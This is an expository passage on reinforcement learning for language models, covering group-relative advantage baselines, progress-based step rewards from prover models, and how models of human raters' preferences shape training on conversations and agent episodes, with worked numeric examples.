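Suppose four answers receive scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so the advantages before the division are −2, 0, 0 and +2. A rater who subtracted an expectation of 5 from each score would instead give −3, −1, −1 and +1. The average would then be −1, and the advantages would still be −2, 0, 0 and +2. Subtracting the group average therefore removes any baseline that applies equally to every answer to the prompt, as a comparison does.

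Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward can't remove the reward model's bias toward certain answers. Suppose the reward model has learned from old thumbs-up data to give 1 to answers in the old model's style and 0 to better answers in the new style. In a group with two of each, the average is 0.5, so the worse answers get +0.5 and the better ones get −0.5. Training then makes the worse style more common.

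The group average also creates policy-dependent feedback, even when the original scores are absolute. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Correct answers in a group of eight | Average | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Credit for a correct answer, before it is divided by the standard deviation, shrinks as the model improves, much as animal trainers praise a reliable action less. The model learns nothing when all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong. *RePO* (the replay method) describes this as a weakness on very easy and very hard tasks.

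*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the group average with no baseline and with the true value of the current policy for that prompt. The group average estimates that true value from a handful of answers. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that using the group average rewards answers for beating other samples instead of for being correct. For example, if a full solution would score 1 and three failed attempts score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.2. The last attempt then has an advantage of +0.2, and training makes that failure more likely.

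### Rewarding progress at each step

A single score for a long solution doesn't show which steps helped. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct final answer. To measure this change, they have a language model, the *prover*, finish the solution many times starting just before the step and many times starting just after it, and they check its final answers automatically.

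The chance of success after a step is a poor measure of the step, because it depends heavily on the position before the step. In one example, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker position raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest chance of success keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. Progress is an advantage, meaning it measures how much the step changes the chance of success, so it separates the effect of the step from the position before it.

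The baseline depends on which model is the prover. If the model in training is its own prover, its advantages add nothing, since ordinary reinforcement learning already uses them. A very weak prover fails after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, so neither one's results distinguish good steps from bad ones.

We can see this by letting the prover make several attempts and counting a success if any of them is correct. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 10% chance of solving the problem and another leaves it with a 30% chance. With K attempts, a chance of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K:

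| Attempts by the prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues likewise found that a prover given four attempts guided a small model's search better than one given two or 32. For their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the model as its own prover. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adding progress rewards to the reward for a correct answer raised accuracy by more than 7% and cut the training needed to reach the same accuracy to about a sixth.

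The prover stayed fixed during training, which usually makes advantages safe to use as an extra reward. But the baselines don't cancel along the solution as they do in ordinary reward shaping, because this method credits each step only with its own progress and not with the progress that follows. The prover's advantages therefore have to agree reasonably well with what helps the model being trained, a condition Setlur and colleagues include in their theory.

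A program checks the answers, so no rater's expectations affect these rewards. A person who scores the steps of a solution, however, might report whether each step is correct, how much it helps, or how surprising it is from this model. Setlur and colleagues show which signal is useful for training, but not which one people give.

### Conversations and agents

The choice of preference model also matters when raters compare excerpts from different conversations. Suppose one excerpt comes from a refund request, and the value of the best possible result falls from 10 to 8 during the excerpt because the chatbot annoys the customer. The other comes from a conversation about a difficult technical fault, and the value of the best possible result stays at 4. Neither excerpt contains any reward yet.

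| What the rater compares | Refund excerpt | Fault excerpt | Probability of choosing the refund excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return | 8 | 4 | 98% |
| Regret | 2 | 0 | 12% |

A developer who assumes the wrong model of how raters judge excerpts could conclude that annoying the customer was good service. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that if both excerpts start from the same message, the starting value cancels. Bootstrapped return and regret then agree if the rater predicts optimal play, but partial return still differs from both.

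Letting both conversations run to the end doesn't fully restore the protection, because users reply unpredictably. One chatbot may succeed because its user happened to mention the crucial detail, and raters may disagree about whether that luck should count, as they may about a winning gamble. Luck also affects agents that browse websites or run programs, since a page may fail to load for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

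*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* shows that the reward implied by a policy contains a term that depends only on the situation. When the model gives one answer and stops, this term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when answers are compared. When the model works in steps, the term carries over into later situations and can affect the value of intermediate steps. The paper avoids this problem by modelling preferences as regret, and reports better results on mathematics and human preference data. It relies on earlier psychological research to argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagined outcomes and alternatives. Better training results don't by themselves show that raters judge this way.

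Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing whole episodes of the same task. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) does this for agents that interact over several rounds. The original DPO formula covers only a single response, so the paper uses a version that adds up the log-probabilities of the agent's own words in every round and leaves out the environment's text. Each comparison then credits every round of the preferred episode and blames every round of the other, including its good moves. Comparing individual rounds would give more precise feedback, but developers would again need to know how raters allow for where each round started and where it might lead. The direct tests of that question used vans and spaceships on small grids, and comparable experiments with people rating conversations or software agents are still missing.
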